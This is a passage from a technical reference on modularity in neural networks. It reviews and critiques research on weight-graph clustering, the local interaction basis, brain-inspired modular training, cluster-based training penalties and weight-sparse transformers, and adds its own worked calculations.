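Both networks have the same weight graph, but C receives a signal 14 times as large in the first as in the second. If A and B belong to one cluster and C to another, the n-cut counts two units of strength crossing the boundary in both networks, even though almost no signal crosses it in the second.

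Putting the signs back would not solve the problem, because whether connections cancel depends on how A and B behave on real inputs, which the two weights into C don't show. If A and B were unrelated, C's input would have a standard deviation of 1.42 whether the weights were +1 and −1 or +1 and +1.

Training may limit the problem. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) points out that L2 regularization pushes weights towards zero if they act only on combinations of neurons that never vary, because those weights make no difference on the training data. If A and B were exact copies, L2 regularization would shrink the weights +1 and −1. Dropout should also discourage cancellation, even though it encourages copies, because switching off A lets B's full signal reach C. But partial cancellation can survive if the small difference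 between A and B is useful.

### Changing the basis

One proposed solution is to replace neurons as the nodes with other directions in the layer's activity. Any set of directions used to describe that activity is called a basis, and the neurons are only one choice. In the example, let u = (A + B)/√2 and v = (A − B)/√2, which are uncorrelated. Because C's weights from A and B are +1 and −1, it receives input only from v, with a weight of √2. Multiplying this weight by v's standard deviation of 0.1 gives an edge strength of 0.14, which is the true size of the signal.

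Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues proved that a fully connected ReLU network with some kinds of redundancy can always be rewritten in a basis with fewer interactions. For example, if some neurons' activity is a weighted sum of other neurons' activity, the network can be rewritten so that those neurons have no connections to the next layer, without changing its outputs on the training data.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turned the idea into a method that works backwards from the output:

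1. Run the network on a dataset and use principal component analysis (PCA) to find uncorrelated directions in each layer's activity. Discard those that hardly vary and rescale the rest to the same variance.
2. Calculate how strongly each direction affects the next layer, using gradients. Rotate the directions so that they should interact with as few directions in the next layer as possible. Discard those with no effect, and scale the others by their importance.
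3. Draw an edge between directions in neighbouring layers, with a strength based on how much one influences the other across the dataset.
4. Find clusters with the Leiden algorithm, a refinement of Louvain that here also maximizes Q.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues first tried the method on five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. These networks represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, so a good method should find roughly one module per frequency. In the simplest network, the method mostly found these modules after the researchers lowered the resolution parameter from 1 to 0.5. The modules in the other networks were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the clustering step was unreliable.

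The results were better for MLPs with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10. These networks needed only 25 interactions between each pair of layers to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. In each layer, a single direction was almost entirely responsible for distinguishing animals from vehicles. When the researchers set this direction to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they had understood what it does.

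The method did not work well on language models. In GPT-2 small, removing 80 to 95% of the interactions caused what the researchers call a relatively large increase in loss. The method did about as well as plain PCA, and its directions were no easier to interpret. The researchers also found no evidence of modularity in the interaction graph. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, the interactions were somewhat sparser, but they found no evidence of modularity there either.

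Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models use superposition, meaning that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. No basis could then give every feature its own direction. We therefore can't tell from the negative result whether these models lack modules or the method used the wrong nodes. The experiments also don't show how much structure the neuron basis hides, because they compare the new basis only with PCA. Saha and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the neuron basis can hide structure, because the separate functions in their recurrent networks appeared only after a change of basis.

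### Choosing which groups to test

One clear advantage of the weight graph over these alternatives is that it needs no data, so researchers can compute it even for a network whose training data are private.

Clustering the weights can also narrow the search for important groups of neurons. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 10²⁵ groups of 16 (calculated for this reference), far too many to ablate. Dividing the network into 16 clusters gives at most 16 groups per layer. In the tests by Hod and colleagues, groups found from the weights were about as likely to be unusually important as those found from activity. For the MNIST MLPs and VGG-16, the weight-based groups were more important.

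Clusters in the weights can match separate jobs when a task has separate parts. Hod and colleagues trained MLPs on images of two narrow digits side by side to output the last digit of their sum. Almost all the clusters in the first hidden layer responded mainly to one side of the image, more clearly than random groups did. This was an easy case for weight graphs because first-layer neurons connect directly to pixels, so their weights show which side they respond to. Deeper neurons have no direct connections to pixels, so finding out which digit they respond to requires running the network.

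## Brain-inspired modular training

Ordinary training does not favor keeping related neurons together, because swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their weights, changes neither the prediction loss nor an L1 or L2 penalty. In a brain, the same swap would matter, because longer connections use more energy and space and delay signals. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which similarly penalizes longer connections in artificial networks. It gives every neuron a position, adds a penalty based on connection length, and swaps neurons to shorten their connections.

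### Evolving networks under a connection cost

An earlier experiment had produced modules by penalizing long connections, without rewarding modularity itself. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved tiny networks instead of training them. Each network took eight pixels as input and had to detect whether the left and right halves both contained a pattern of interest. Over 25,000 generations, the better networks were copied more often, with random mutations. Half of the 100 runs selected only for performance. The others also selected for low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, though this second goal applied only a quarter of the time.

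Q reached 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. When Clune and colleagues split each network into its two best modules, the left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56% of the runs with a connection cost and in none of the runs without one. The typical network with a connection cost solved the task perfectly, while the typical network without one got 98% of the answers right. When the task changed to reporting a pattern in either half, networks evolved with a connection cost adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for those evolved without one.

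Two of the control experiments are important for interpreting BIMT. Penalizing the number of connections gave similar results to penalizing their length, so sparsity alone can produce much of the effect. The penalty also raised Q, though by less, on a task that required information from all eight pixels at once. Penalizing connections can therefore raise a network's score even when the task has no separate parts.

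### How BIMT works

For an MLP, the method has five steps:

1. Place each layer at a height of y\* above the previous one, and space its neurons evenly across a width A.
2. Add the connection cost to the loss.
3. Give each neuron an importance score equal to its degree in the weight graph, the total strength of its connections.
4. Take the k most important neurons in each layer. For each of them, try a swap with every other neuron in the layer, and make the swap that reduces the connection cost most, if any does.
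5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at intervals during training, typically every 200 training steps.

The full loss is

ℓ = ℓ_pred + λ(Σ d|w| + Σ y\*|b|),

where ℓ_pred is the prediction loss, w a weight, d the length of its connection, b a bias, and λ the strength of the penalty. A connection's length is the sideways distance between its two neurons plus y\*. If A is 0, all connections are equally long and the penalty becomes ordinary L1 regularization.

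Swaps are necessary because gradient descent changes weights only gradually. If an important connection starts out long, gradient descent may leave it long, because weakening it would harm the predictions. A swap moves the neuron in one step without changing the network's output. Liu and colleagues give the complexity of a round of swaps as O(nkL) for L layers of n neurons, which counts the swaps to test. Each test also has to add up the length penalties on two neurons' connections, so the arithmetic grows roughly as n²kL (calculated for this reference).

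The four-neuron network with inputs a and b and outputs c and d illustrates the effect of a swap. Suppose d is directly above a and c is directly above b, with y\* = 0.5 and a sideways distance of 0.5 between neighbours. Straight connections then have length 0.5 and diagonal ones length 1. The table shows the cost before and after swapping c and d. These values were calculated for this reference, with A = 1 because the published formulas apply A twice.

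| Connection | Absolute weight | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to c | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| a to d | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| b to c | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| b to d | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.85 | 1.15 |

The swap reduces the penalty by 38%, but it doesn't change the weight graph, so n-cut, Q and C stay the same. It affects later training, because the penalty pulls each weight towards zero with a force proportional to the connection's length. Before the swap, the penalty pulled twice as hard on the two strong connections as on the two weak ones. The swap reverses this ratio, so the stronger pull is now on the weak connections, which are the ones between the clusters.

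### What each ingredient adds

Liu and colleagues compared versions of the method on a small regression problem with two outputs, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. L1 regularization alone produced a sparse network with no visible modules. Adding either the length penalty or the neuron swaps made the network diagram clearer, and adding both made it clearest, with two parallel modules. The full method had a slightly higher loss than training without regularization, but a lower loss than L1 alone. After pruning, the two versions with a length penalty had the best balance between loss and number of weights.

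Plain L1 ignores neuron positions, and swaps change neither the network's output nor its weight graph. Training with L1 and swaps but no length penalty therefore gives the same network as L1 alone with its neurons rearranged, apart from possible side effects on the optimizer, which keeps running averages for each weight. Only the length penalty can raise a clustering score above what L1 achieves. Swaps help by making sure the penalty falls on the right connections.

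Swapping by itself does not always make a network's structure clear. *KAN 2.0* (2024) applied BIMT's swap step to MLPs and to Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a function for each connection instead of a single weight. On one of two tasks with a known modular structure, the MLP's overall structure remained unclear with or without swaps.

### Experiments on small tasks

BIMT usually had a small effect on performance in the experiments by Liu and colleagues:

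| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Three formulas with shared terms | loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| One nested formula | loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Addition modulo 59 | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Permutations of four objects | accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST | accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Regression by a small transformer | loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |

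Whether the drop in performance is small depends on the measure. The losses on the formulas stayed low but rose by factors of 1.3 to 11, and the MNIST network made a third more errors (calculated for this reference).

The formulas gave the clearest modules. In the first task, one output depended only on x₂ and x₄ and the other only on x₁ and x₃, and the trained network split into two separate parts. For the three formulas built from x₁², x₂² and x₃², one layer had exactly three active neurons, one for each square. For the nested formula, the square root of (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)², one layer had a single active neuron, which closely tracked the quantity under the root.

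In the next task, an MLP had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. The network received each number as an embedding, a learned list of 32 values. BIMT produced three modules. In two of them, the embeddings of the 59 numbers formed a circle, which suits remainders because 0 follows 58. In the third, they formed a three-dimensional bow tie.

When Liu and colleagues removed one module at a time, accuracy fell from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. They compare this to majority voting, but if each module could find the answer alone, the network should cope well with losing one. It seems more likely that each module narrows down the answer and the output layer adds up the evidence. An engineer could still study each circle on its own, but the modules do not show a double dissociation, because the network needs all three for the same job.

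The modules varied with the random seed, and there was usually an odd number of them. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the initial weights noticeably changed the later layers, though the modules mostly stayed in the same positions.

The permutation task was to combine two rearrangements of four objects into one. Only nine embedding neurons stayed active, which Liu and colleagues link to the 3-by-3 matrices that can represent these rearrangements. However, they report in their appendix that the nine values are not a linear transformation of those matrices. The best linear fit left a relative squared error of 0.56, so the match in number may be a coincidence. One neuron had a clear meaning, since its sign showed whether a rearrangement was even or odd.

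For MNIST, Liu and colleagues arranged each layer as a flat sheet and stacked the sheets in three dimensions. BIMT removed the connections to the unused pixels at the edge of the image and limited first-layer neurons to smaller patches of it. These changes made the connections more local, but locality is not the same as modularity. A network whose neurons connect only to their neighbours may have no natural boundaries and still get a high Q, like the chain of nodes that Guimerà and colleagues analysed.

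Liu and colleagues judged modularity by looking at drawings of the networks. They don't report n-cut or Q, or compare the networks with shuffled copies. A shuffle test would need care, because BIMT includes L1 regularization, which can make shuffled copies score deceptively well.

### Position and function in recurrent networks

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) added a statistical test in *Growing Brains*. They placed the 400 hidden neurons of a recurrent network on a 20-by-20 grid and used BIMT to train it on 20 simple cognitive tasks with shared subtasks. About 100 neurons ended up important. The researchers grouped these by how much their activity varied in each task, then counted the isolated neurons, those with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours on the grid. For comparison, they shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times.

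The BIMT network had significantly fewer isolated neurons than shuffled versions of itself. Networks trained with L1 or without regularization did not, as expected, because nothing in their training depends on position. The BIMT result is more informative because the penalty acts only on weights, yet neurons with similar functions ended up side by side. A harder set of 84 tasks gave similar results.

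This is better evidence than a drawing that structure and function are linked. But it doesn't show relative clusterability, because moving neurons together with their connections leaves the weight graph unchanged. The researchers also didn't ablate the groups to see whether the tasks depended on separate groups.

Other researchers have found similar effects in recurrent networks. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues also placed a recurrent network in space under physical constraints, and MRC CBU's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023) reports that it developed some key characteristics of human brains. Soligo and colleagues summarize these as energy efficiency and clustering. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, modularity rose steadily as the researchers strengthened a distance-based penalty. In networks without that penalty, modularity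 seemed to peak under weaker regularization. This suggests that penalizing distance increases modularity more than sparsity alone does.

### Does BIMT make circuits easier to find?

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether BIMT helps an automated method find circuits, small subnetworks responsible for one behaviour. The networks were five MNIST MLPs, each trained with a different method. The searches were for a circuit that detects circles and then for one that detects straight lines. To find the first circuit, the method runs a network on an 8, which contains circles, and on a 3, which doesn't. It then copies one neuron's activity from the first run into the second and measures how much closer the output gets to the output for the 8. The neurons with the largest effects form the circuit.

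In the table, a lower difference means the circuit's output is closer to the full network's. The sparsity values are for the circuit for circles.

| Training | Difference, circles | Difference, lines | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.6% |
| L1 and length charge | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 98.2% |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 96.3% |
| L1 only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.5% |
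| No regularization | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from regularization of any kind. For straight lines, BIMT and plain L1 are practically tied. The margins of error also leave out variation between training runs, because Nainani resampled the images but trained only one network per method. The two rows without a length penalty give a rough idea of this variation. They should describe nearly the same network with its neurons in different places, yet their sparsity differs by 0.8 percentage points. That is more than the gap between BIMT and L1 with a length penalty, but much less than the roughly 3-point gap between BIMT and plain L1.

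Nainani also reports that circuit discovery was fastest with BIMT, but the gain over the unregularized network was only 1.7% for circles (calculated for this reference). Image classification time differed by just as much between the BIMT and L1 networks, which have the same architecture and should be equally fast. Timing noise could therefore explain the gain. The drawbacks were larger, since swaps drastically lengthened training and required about 1.5 times the memory.

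### Modules that control movement

The strongest evidence that penalizing connection length can create modules with separate functions comes from Soligo and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to move around small grids. In one task, the agent had to reach the correct key of two. In two others, one of them three-dimensional, it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. Each agent chose its moves using an MLP with two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

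Soligo and colleagues changed BIMT's penalty to

λ Σ log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1).

The logarithm favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. The L1 penalty is the same for two weights of 1 as for a single weight of 2, whereas log(|w| + 1) gives a total of 1.39 for the pair and 1.10 for the single weight (calculated for this reference). Subtracting 0.95 from each connection's length makes sideways distance matter more. Connection lengths range from 1 to about 1.41, so after the subtraction, the penalty per unit of small weight is about nine times as large for the longest connection as for the shortest (calculated for this reference).

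As the penalty grew stronger, the networks split into modules for different directions of movement. Between the weakest and strongest penalties in the main comparison, average isolation rose from 0.78 to 0.95, and agreement between weight clusters and activity clusters rose from 0.24 to 0.83. These figures come from the corrected Louvain procedure, which favours high values of both scores. Sparsity alone also raises isolation, and Soligo and colleagues did not compare the networks with shuffled copies.

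In the ablations, weighting the penalty by connection length and swapping neurons each raised isolation, but by less when the penalty was stronger, probably because a very sparse network splits into separate pathways anyway. Only the length weighting improved agreement with the activity clusters.

To find out what the modules did, the researchers disabled them one at a time by setting all their weights to −50, then recorded the agent's moves over 10,000 episodes. This table shows a key-task network trained with a strong penalty:

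| Network | Up or down | Left or right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| First module disabled | 2% | 98% | 35% |
| Second module disabled | 97% | 3% | 39% |

This apparent double dissociation is easy to produce, because each module includes the output neurons for its own moves, and large negative weights tend to suppress those outputs whatever the module normally computes. The result therefore mainly confirms which moves each module is connected to. More tellingly, disabling a module in the obstacle tasks did not increase the share of moves that ended in failure, so the remaining modules could still make reasonable decisions. The separation also depends on the strength of the penalty. In a key-task network with a weaker penalty, disabling the left-right module reduced left and right moves only from 50% to 28%.

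At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the agents' success fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks, but by only 0.8% in the key task. The networks had at least about 90% fewer weights, and training took 17% longer.

In a further experiment, a simplified network exposed a flaw in an agent that played the video game Pong. The network relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle. This worked only because the opponent always followed the ball, so the agent would have failed against an opponent that played differently. After Soligo and colleagues removed that input, retrained agents could still win every game. This result owes more to sparsity than to modularity, since the Pong network had only one module.

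### From toy networks to language models

Each experiment in *Seeing is Believing* took at most two hours on a laptop processor. Liu and colleagues leave open whether BIMT works on large language models and suggest fine-tuning existing ones with it. A search of preprints for this reference found no application of BIMT to a larger transformer.

A transformer trained with brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) had two layers, one attention head per layer and a residual stream of width 32. Given one example of a number multiplied by an unknown factor, it had to multiply a second number by the same factor. BIMT made the network very sparse and showed which neurons were active. The factor was harder to find because no single neuron contained it and pairs of neurons encoded it nonlinearly.

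Even this small model required new decisions about positions. All layers share the residual stream, so swapping two of its dimensions in one layer means swapping them in every layer, and each dimension has the same horizontal position at every depth. If an early module on the left and a late module on the right both use a dimension, at least one of them needs long connections, which BIMT penalizes. In attention layers, neurons can only change places within the same head, but whole heads can also be swapped. Liu and colleagues also removed layer normalization, which rescales the stream's values, because it conflicts with sparsity. Nearly all large language models use some form of normalization, so BIMT would need a way to handle it.

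Wide layers cause another problem because BIMT fits every layer into the same width A, which puts their neurons closer together. With A = 2, y\* = 0.5 and modules of 50 consecutive neurons, the average penalty on a connection to the neighbouring module is 80% higher than on one within the module in a layer of 100 neurons, but only 1% higher in a layer of 12,288 (calculated for this reference). In the larger layer, the penalty would hardly discourage connections between neighbouring modules. Making A grow with the layer would fix this but would also greatly increase the penalty on the longest connections, so λ would need adjusting. *Paying the Price for Reach* (2025) found that the best strength for a connection penalty depended on network size even in recurrent networks.

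Computing time is probably a smaller obstacle. In GPT-2 small, a round of swaps with k = 30 would take roughly 11 billion multiplications, less than a thousandth of the work in one training step on 50,000 tokens (calculated for this reference). The overhead Nainani measured may be high because the networks were so small that the rest of training took little time.

At the scale of GPT-2 small, the models most similar to those trained with BIMT are topographic language models, which place neurons on a grid and encourage neighbours to behave alike. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) trained a 12-layer transformer with an extra loss that is low when nearby neurons have correlated activity. They treat this as a computationally efficient substitute for minimizing wiring length. The extra loss raised the model's prediction loss from 2.966 to 3.075, so the model gave the correct next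 token about 10% less probability on average (calculated for this reference).

TopoLM treats depth in almost the opposite way to BIMT. Rathi and colleagues gave each layer its own random arrangement of neurons, because otherwise the model satisfied the extra loss by copying one spatial pattern through all its layers. BIMT needs positions to line up between layers so that a module can span several of them.

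Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, instead encouraged neighbouring neurons to have similar incoming weights. They applied this to feed-forward layers in two kinds of language model with about 125 million parameters, and the models scored close to ordinary ones on a grammar test. The more spatially organized the networks were, the fewer independent dimensions their activity had, so neighbours may have become partial copies of one another. A third method, *Topoformer* (2025), restricts attention layers to local connections. None of the three methods penalizes the length of connections between layers, so they provide little evidence about how BIMT would perform at this size.

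It is also unclear why a language model should benefit from short connections. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) argues that wiring that is optimal under a limited budget is just an extra constraint in a model without one. Any benefit would have to come from easier interpretation, and shortening connections is only an indirect way to achieve that. Penalizing connections between clusters is more direct and does not require giving neurons coordinates.

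## Training that penalizes connections between clusters

Training a network on a clustering score requires a score that changes smoothly with the weights. The n-cut that spectral clustering finds doesn't change smoothly, because k-means puts each neuron in exactly one cluster, and a tiny change in a weight can move a neuron to another cluster. Filan and colleagues therefore penalized the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian.

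### Penalizing the eigenvalues

By the Cheeger inequalities, a large kth eigenvalue rules out k well-separated clusters and a small enough one guarantees them, so lowering the eigenvalue should also lower the n-cut. The penalty doesn't specify which neurons belong together, so training can determine the grouping.

Gradient descent also needs to know how each weight affects the eigenvalue. Filan and colleagues work this out as follows:

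1. Replace the normalized Laplacian D⁻¹L with D^(−1/2)LD^(−1/2), which has the same eigenvalues but is symmetric.
2. Use a standard result for symmetric matrices with distinct eigenvalues: the derivative of an eigenvalue with respect to the matrix is uuᵀ, where u is its eigenvector, scaled to length 1.
3. Apply the chain rule, since each edge affects the matrix both directly and through the degrees of its two nodes.
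4. Multiply by the sign of the weight, because the strength of an edge is the weight's absolute value.

For an edge between nodes i and j, the derivative simplifies to (calculated for this reference)

∂λ/∂|w| = (vᵢ − vⱼ)² − λ(vᵢ² + vⱼ²),

where v = D^(−1/2)u. The first term is large when the eigenvector puts the two neurons far apart, so the penalty weakens edges between clusters. Within a cluster the first term is close to zero and the second strengthens the edge. In the six-neuron network with two columns, the derivative of the second eigenvalue is 0.45 for each weight between the columns and −0.05 for each weight within one. The penalty therefore weakens the former nine times as fast as it strengthens the latter (calculated for this reference).

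Computing eigenvalues throughout training was slow, largely because of a coding problem that Filan and colleagues noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. So they tested the penalty on a small MLP with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. It has 251 neurons, including inputs and outputs (calculated for this reference). They trained ten networks with a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues and ten without. The gap is again the percentage below shuffled copies (calculated for this reference).

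| Penalty | Pruned | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | −9.7% | 95.9% |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4.3% | 93.4% |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 12.7% | 89.6% |

The penalty lowered the n-cut with and without pruning. Filan and colleagues conclude that it made the networks more clusterable, both in absolute terms and relative to their shuffled copies, but the relative improvement appears only after pruning. Before pruning, the penalized networks were less clusterable on average than their shuffled copies. Even after pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut of the shuffled copies by 1.12, about 70% of the reduction in the networks themselves (calculated for this reference), so much of the improvement comes from making the weights more uneven.

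The number of clusters may partly explain the poor result before pruning. The penalty targeted the first four eigenvalues, which concern divisions into at most four clusters, but the n-cut was calculated for twelve. Four completely separate clusters, each split arbitrarily into three, would still have an n-cut of 8 (calculated for this reference). Calculating the n-cut for four clusters would have been a fairer test of the penalty.

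The penalty did not reduce accuracy before pruning, but after pruning the penalized networks made 58% more errors than networks trained without it (calculated for this reference). Filan and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as small.

### Starting with clusters

Filan and colleagues also tried a method that takes less computation and changes only the initial weights. It randomly gives each hidden neuron one of c tags. It then multiplies weights between neurons with different tags by a number β below 1, and weights between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1), which keeps the average absolute weight the same.

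For MLPs, they used ten tags and β = 0.6, so weights between neurons with the same tag grew by a factor of 4.6. Those weights then made up 46% of the connection strength between hidden layers, instead of 10% (calculated for this reference). For convolutional networks they used β = 0.8, which gives only 28%. These are the results for MNIST, with gaps calculated for this reference:

| Network | Pruned | Ordinary start, n-cut | Gap | Clustered start, n-cut | Gap |
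|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | no | 10.02 | 1.4% | 8.72 | 13.4% |
| MLP | yes | 8.88 | 3.3% | 5.75 | 37.5% |
| Small convolutional | no | 10.69 | −0.1% | 10.53 | 1.2% |
| Small convolutional | yes | 10.46 | −4.3% | 10.15 | −1.5% |

In pruned MLPs, the chance that a connection leads out of its cluster fell from 0.74 to 0.48 (calculated for this reference), with almost no loss of accuracy. The shuffled copies scored 9.20, almost the same as shuffled copies of networks trained from an ordinary initialization (9.18). Unlike the eigenvalue penalty, this method changed where the weights were but hardly affected how uneven they were.

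The method had little effect on the small convolutional networks, and each VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 was less clusterable than at least some of its shuffled copies. The weaker starting clusters may partly explain this, so the results don't show that convolutional networks are hard to cluster.

A low n-cut is also weak evidence about function, because the tags were assigned at random before training. Training may have given each group its own function, but it could also have left the groups largely as they were because nothing in the loss favoured mixing them. Ablation would be needed to distinguish these possibilities.

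### Training on the within-cluster fraction

In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, an earlier version of *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained networks to increase the within-cluster fraction C. For each weight matrix they wanted to make modular, they subtracted λC from the usual prediction loss.

They choose the clusters in advance by dividing each layer into equal blocks of consecutive neurons. They first tried spectral clustering, both on the weights and on the similarity of the weights' gradients during training. The gradient-based clusters gave a slightly better start, but the advantage disappeared during training. In a network with random initial weights, the neurons in a hidden layer start out interchangeable, so arbitrary blocks should work as well as any others.

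With fixed clusters, computing C for an n-by-n matrix takes O(n²) time, because it only requires squaring each weight and adding the result to one or two sums. Ordinary training already uses every weight several times for each token, so computing C adds negligible time when batches are large.

If S is the sum of all squared weights in the matrix, the derivative of C is 2w(1 − C)/S for a weight w inside a cluster and −2wC/S for a weight between clusters (calculated for this reference). The pull on a weight between clusters is proportional to the weight, so it fades as the weight shrinks, while L1 regularization and the eigenvalue penalty keep pulling on small weights. Training on C therefore tends to leave many small connections between clusters.

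### How clusterable the networks were before

Before this training, Golechha and colleagues measured a C of about 0.6 with two clusters in a network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.5 for an arbitrary division.

Even this small excess over 0.5 may be due to chance, since spectral clustering finds some good groupings in random weights too. For a layer of Gaussian weights between m and n neurons, two clusters found this way have a C of about

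0.5 + 0.42(1/√m + 1/√n),

provided that the row and column clusters are paired correctly (calculated for this reference). A layer of weights between 64 neurons and 64 others, like one that Golechha and colleagues clustered in their CIFAR-10 network, would score about 0.60 with random weights.

The language model Pythia-70m also scored 0.60 with two clusters. Its feed-forward matrices connect 512 dimensions to 2,048 neurons, so random weights would score about 0.53 (calculated for this reference). This value of C therefore suggests some structure in Pythia-70m, although it is consistent with chance in the small network.

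The scores for more clusters are harder to interpret:

| Clusters | Arbitrary division | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Absolute weight between clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 | 28% |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 | 39% |

With four, six or eight clusters, Pythia initially scored below 1/k, which can't happen if the clusters are paired well. Shifting the column clusters along one at a time gives k pairings, which together cover every block of the matrix exactly once. Their average C is therefore 1/k, so the best pairing must score at least 1/k (calculated for this reference). Golechha and colleagues must have used poorly matched or arbitrary clusters, so these figures may understate how clusterable Pythia was.

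The last column, calculated for this reference, gives the estimated share of absolute weight that still runs between clusters after two epochs of fine-tuning. The estimate assumes that weights inside and between clusters have distributions of the same shape that differ only in scale. With eight clusters, C reaches 0.946, but an estimated 39% of the absolute weight still runs between clusters, because those weights are small but fill seven eighths of the matrix. The same matrix would score as much less modular on the n-cut, which uses absolute weights.

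### Smaller circuits but no more specialization

Golechha and colleagues tested their loss on models of increasing size. In a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, every component became completely clusterable and the model still solved the task. Its embeddings used nearly the same frequencies as those of an ordinary model, which suggests it learned the same algorithm.

The researchers trained a small convolutional network with four clusters on CIFAR-10. For each class, they removed the connections it did not need and counted the remaining parameters, a count they call the effective circuit size. On average, the circuits in an ordinary network had 61% more parameters than those in the clustered one, which means clustering made circuits 38% smaller (calculated for this reference).

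Some of this reduction is almost automatic. With four clusters, the loss pushes three quarters of a layer's weights towards zero, and an algorithm that removes unimportant connections will remove many of them. Comparing the clustered network with one trained to have as many small weights in arbitrary places would show how much the clusters themselves contribute.

The earlier version of the paper also reported that the clusters specialized. Golechha and colleagues switched off each cluster on its own to test whether it was necessary for recognizing a class, then switched off all the others to test whether it was sufficient. One cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer, and another for recognizing trucks. But these results came only from the clustered network. Any four groups of neurons are likely to differ in which classes they help with, so showing that clustering increased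 specialization would require a comparison with an ordinary network.

The paper's earlier abstract described models that "learn different, disjoint, and smaller circuits", but the later version reports that clustered models form smaller circuits without showing more task specialization.

The experiments on GPT-2 small show how easily redundancy can be mistaken for specialization. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text and made its feed-forward matrices modular. In every layer except the first, the matrices that read from the residual stream could be made more clusterable without hurting performance than the matrices that write to it could. The researchers then took samples that the intact model predicted correctly and ran the model on them with only one of its four clusters switched on.

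According to the main text, most samples in the modular model need only one or two clusters, while many in the ordinary model need three or four. The appendix instead defines these numbers as counts of the clusters that fail when used alone. By that definition, the modular model had more samples for which only one cluster failed, so each of the other three was sufficient alone. Those clusters would be interchangeable, which is nearly the opposite of specialized. In the ordinary model, about 30% of samples had no cluster that was sufficient alone, compared with about 1% in the modular model.

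The clusters may also have become less important. The ablations left attention and the residual stream in place, and these may be enough to predict many tokens.

The largest model, with about a billion parameters, was a version of Gemma, Google's family of open language models. Golechha and colleagues divided it into four clusters and used questions from organic, inorganic and physical chemistry to test whether different clusters specialized in different subjects. Here too, clustering did not increase specialization.

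Golechha and colleagues also give two theoretical reasons why modular layers should be simpler, but neither holds in general. The first is based on the number of possible on/off patterns of ReLU neurons. They add the numbers for the separate modules, but the numbers for independent modules should be multiplied. Two modules of two neurons each allow up to 4 × 4 = 16 patterns, the same as four neurons without modules (calculated for this reference).

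The second is that a modular layer can fit exponentially fewer features in nearly perpendicular directions. This is true only if each feature must stay within one module, because a matrix with separate blocks can still produce activity in every direction of the layer, including those that combine modules.

### Transformers with very few weights

Another approach limits how many connections a network has, without specifying where they go. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also let each neuron keep a few connections even when those weights were not among the largest, and set all but about a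 quarter of the activations at each point in the network to zero.

Most of the models had eight layers and a residual stream of width 2,048. To measure how easy the models were to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss below a target, replacing each removed node's activity with its average. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

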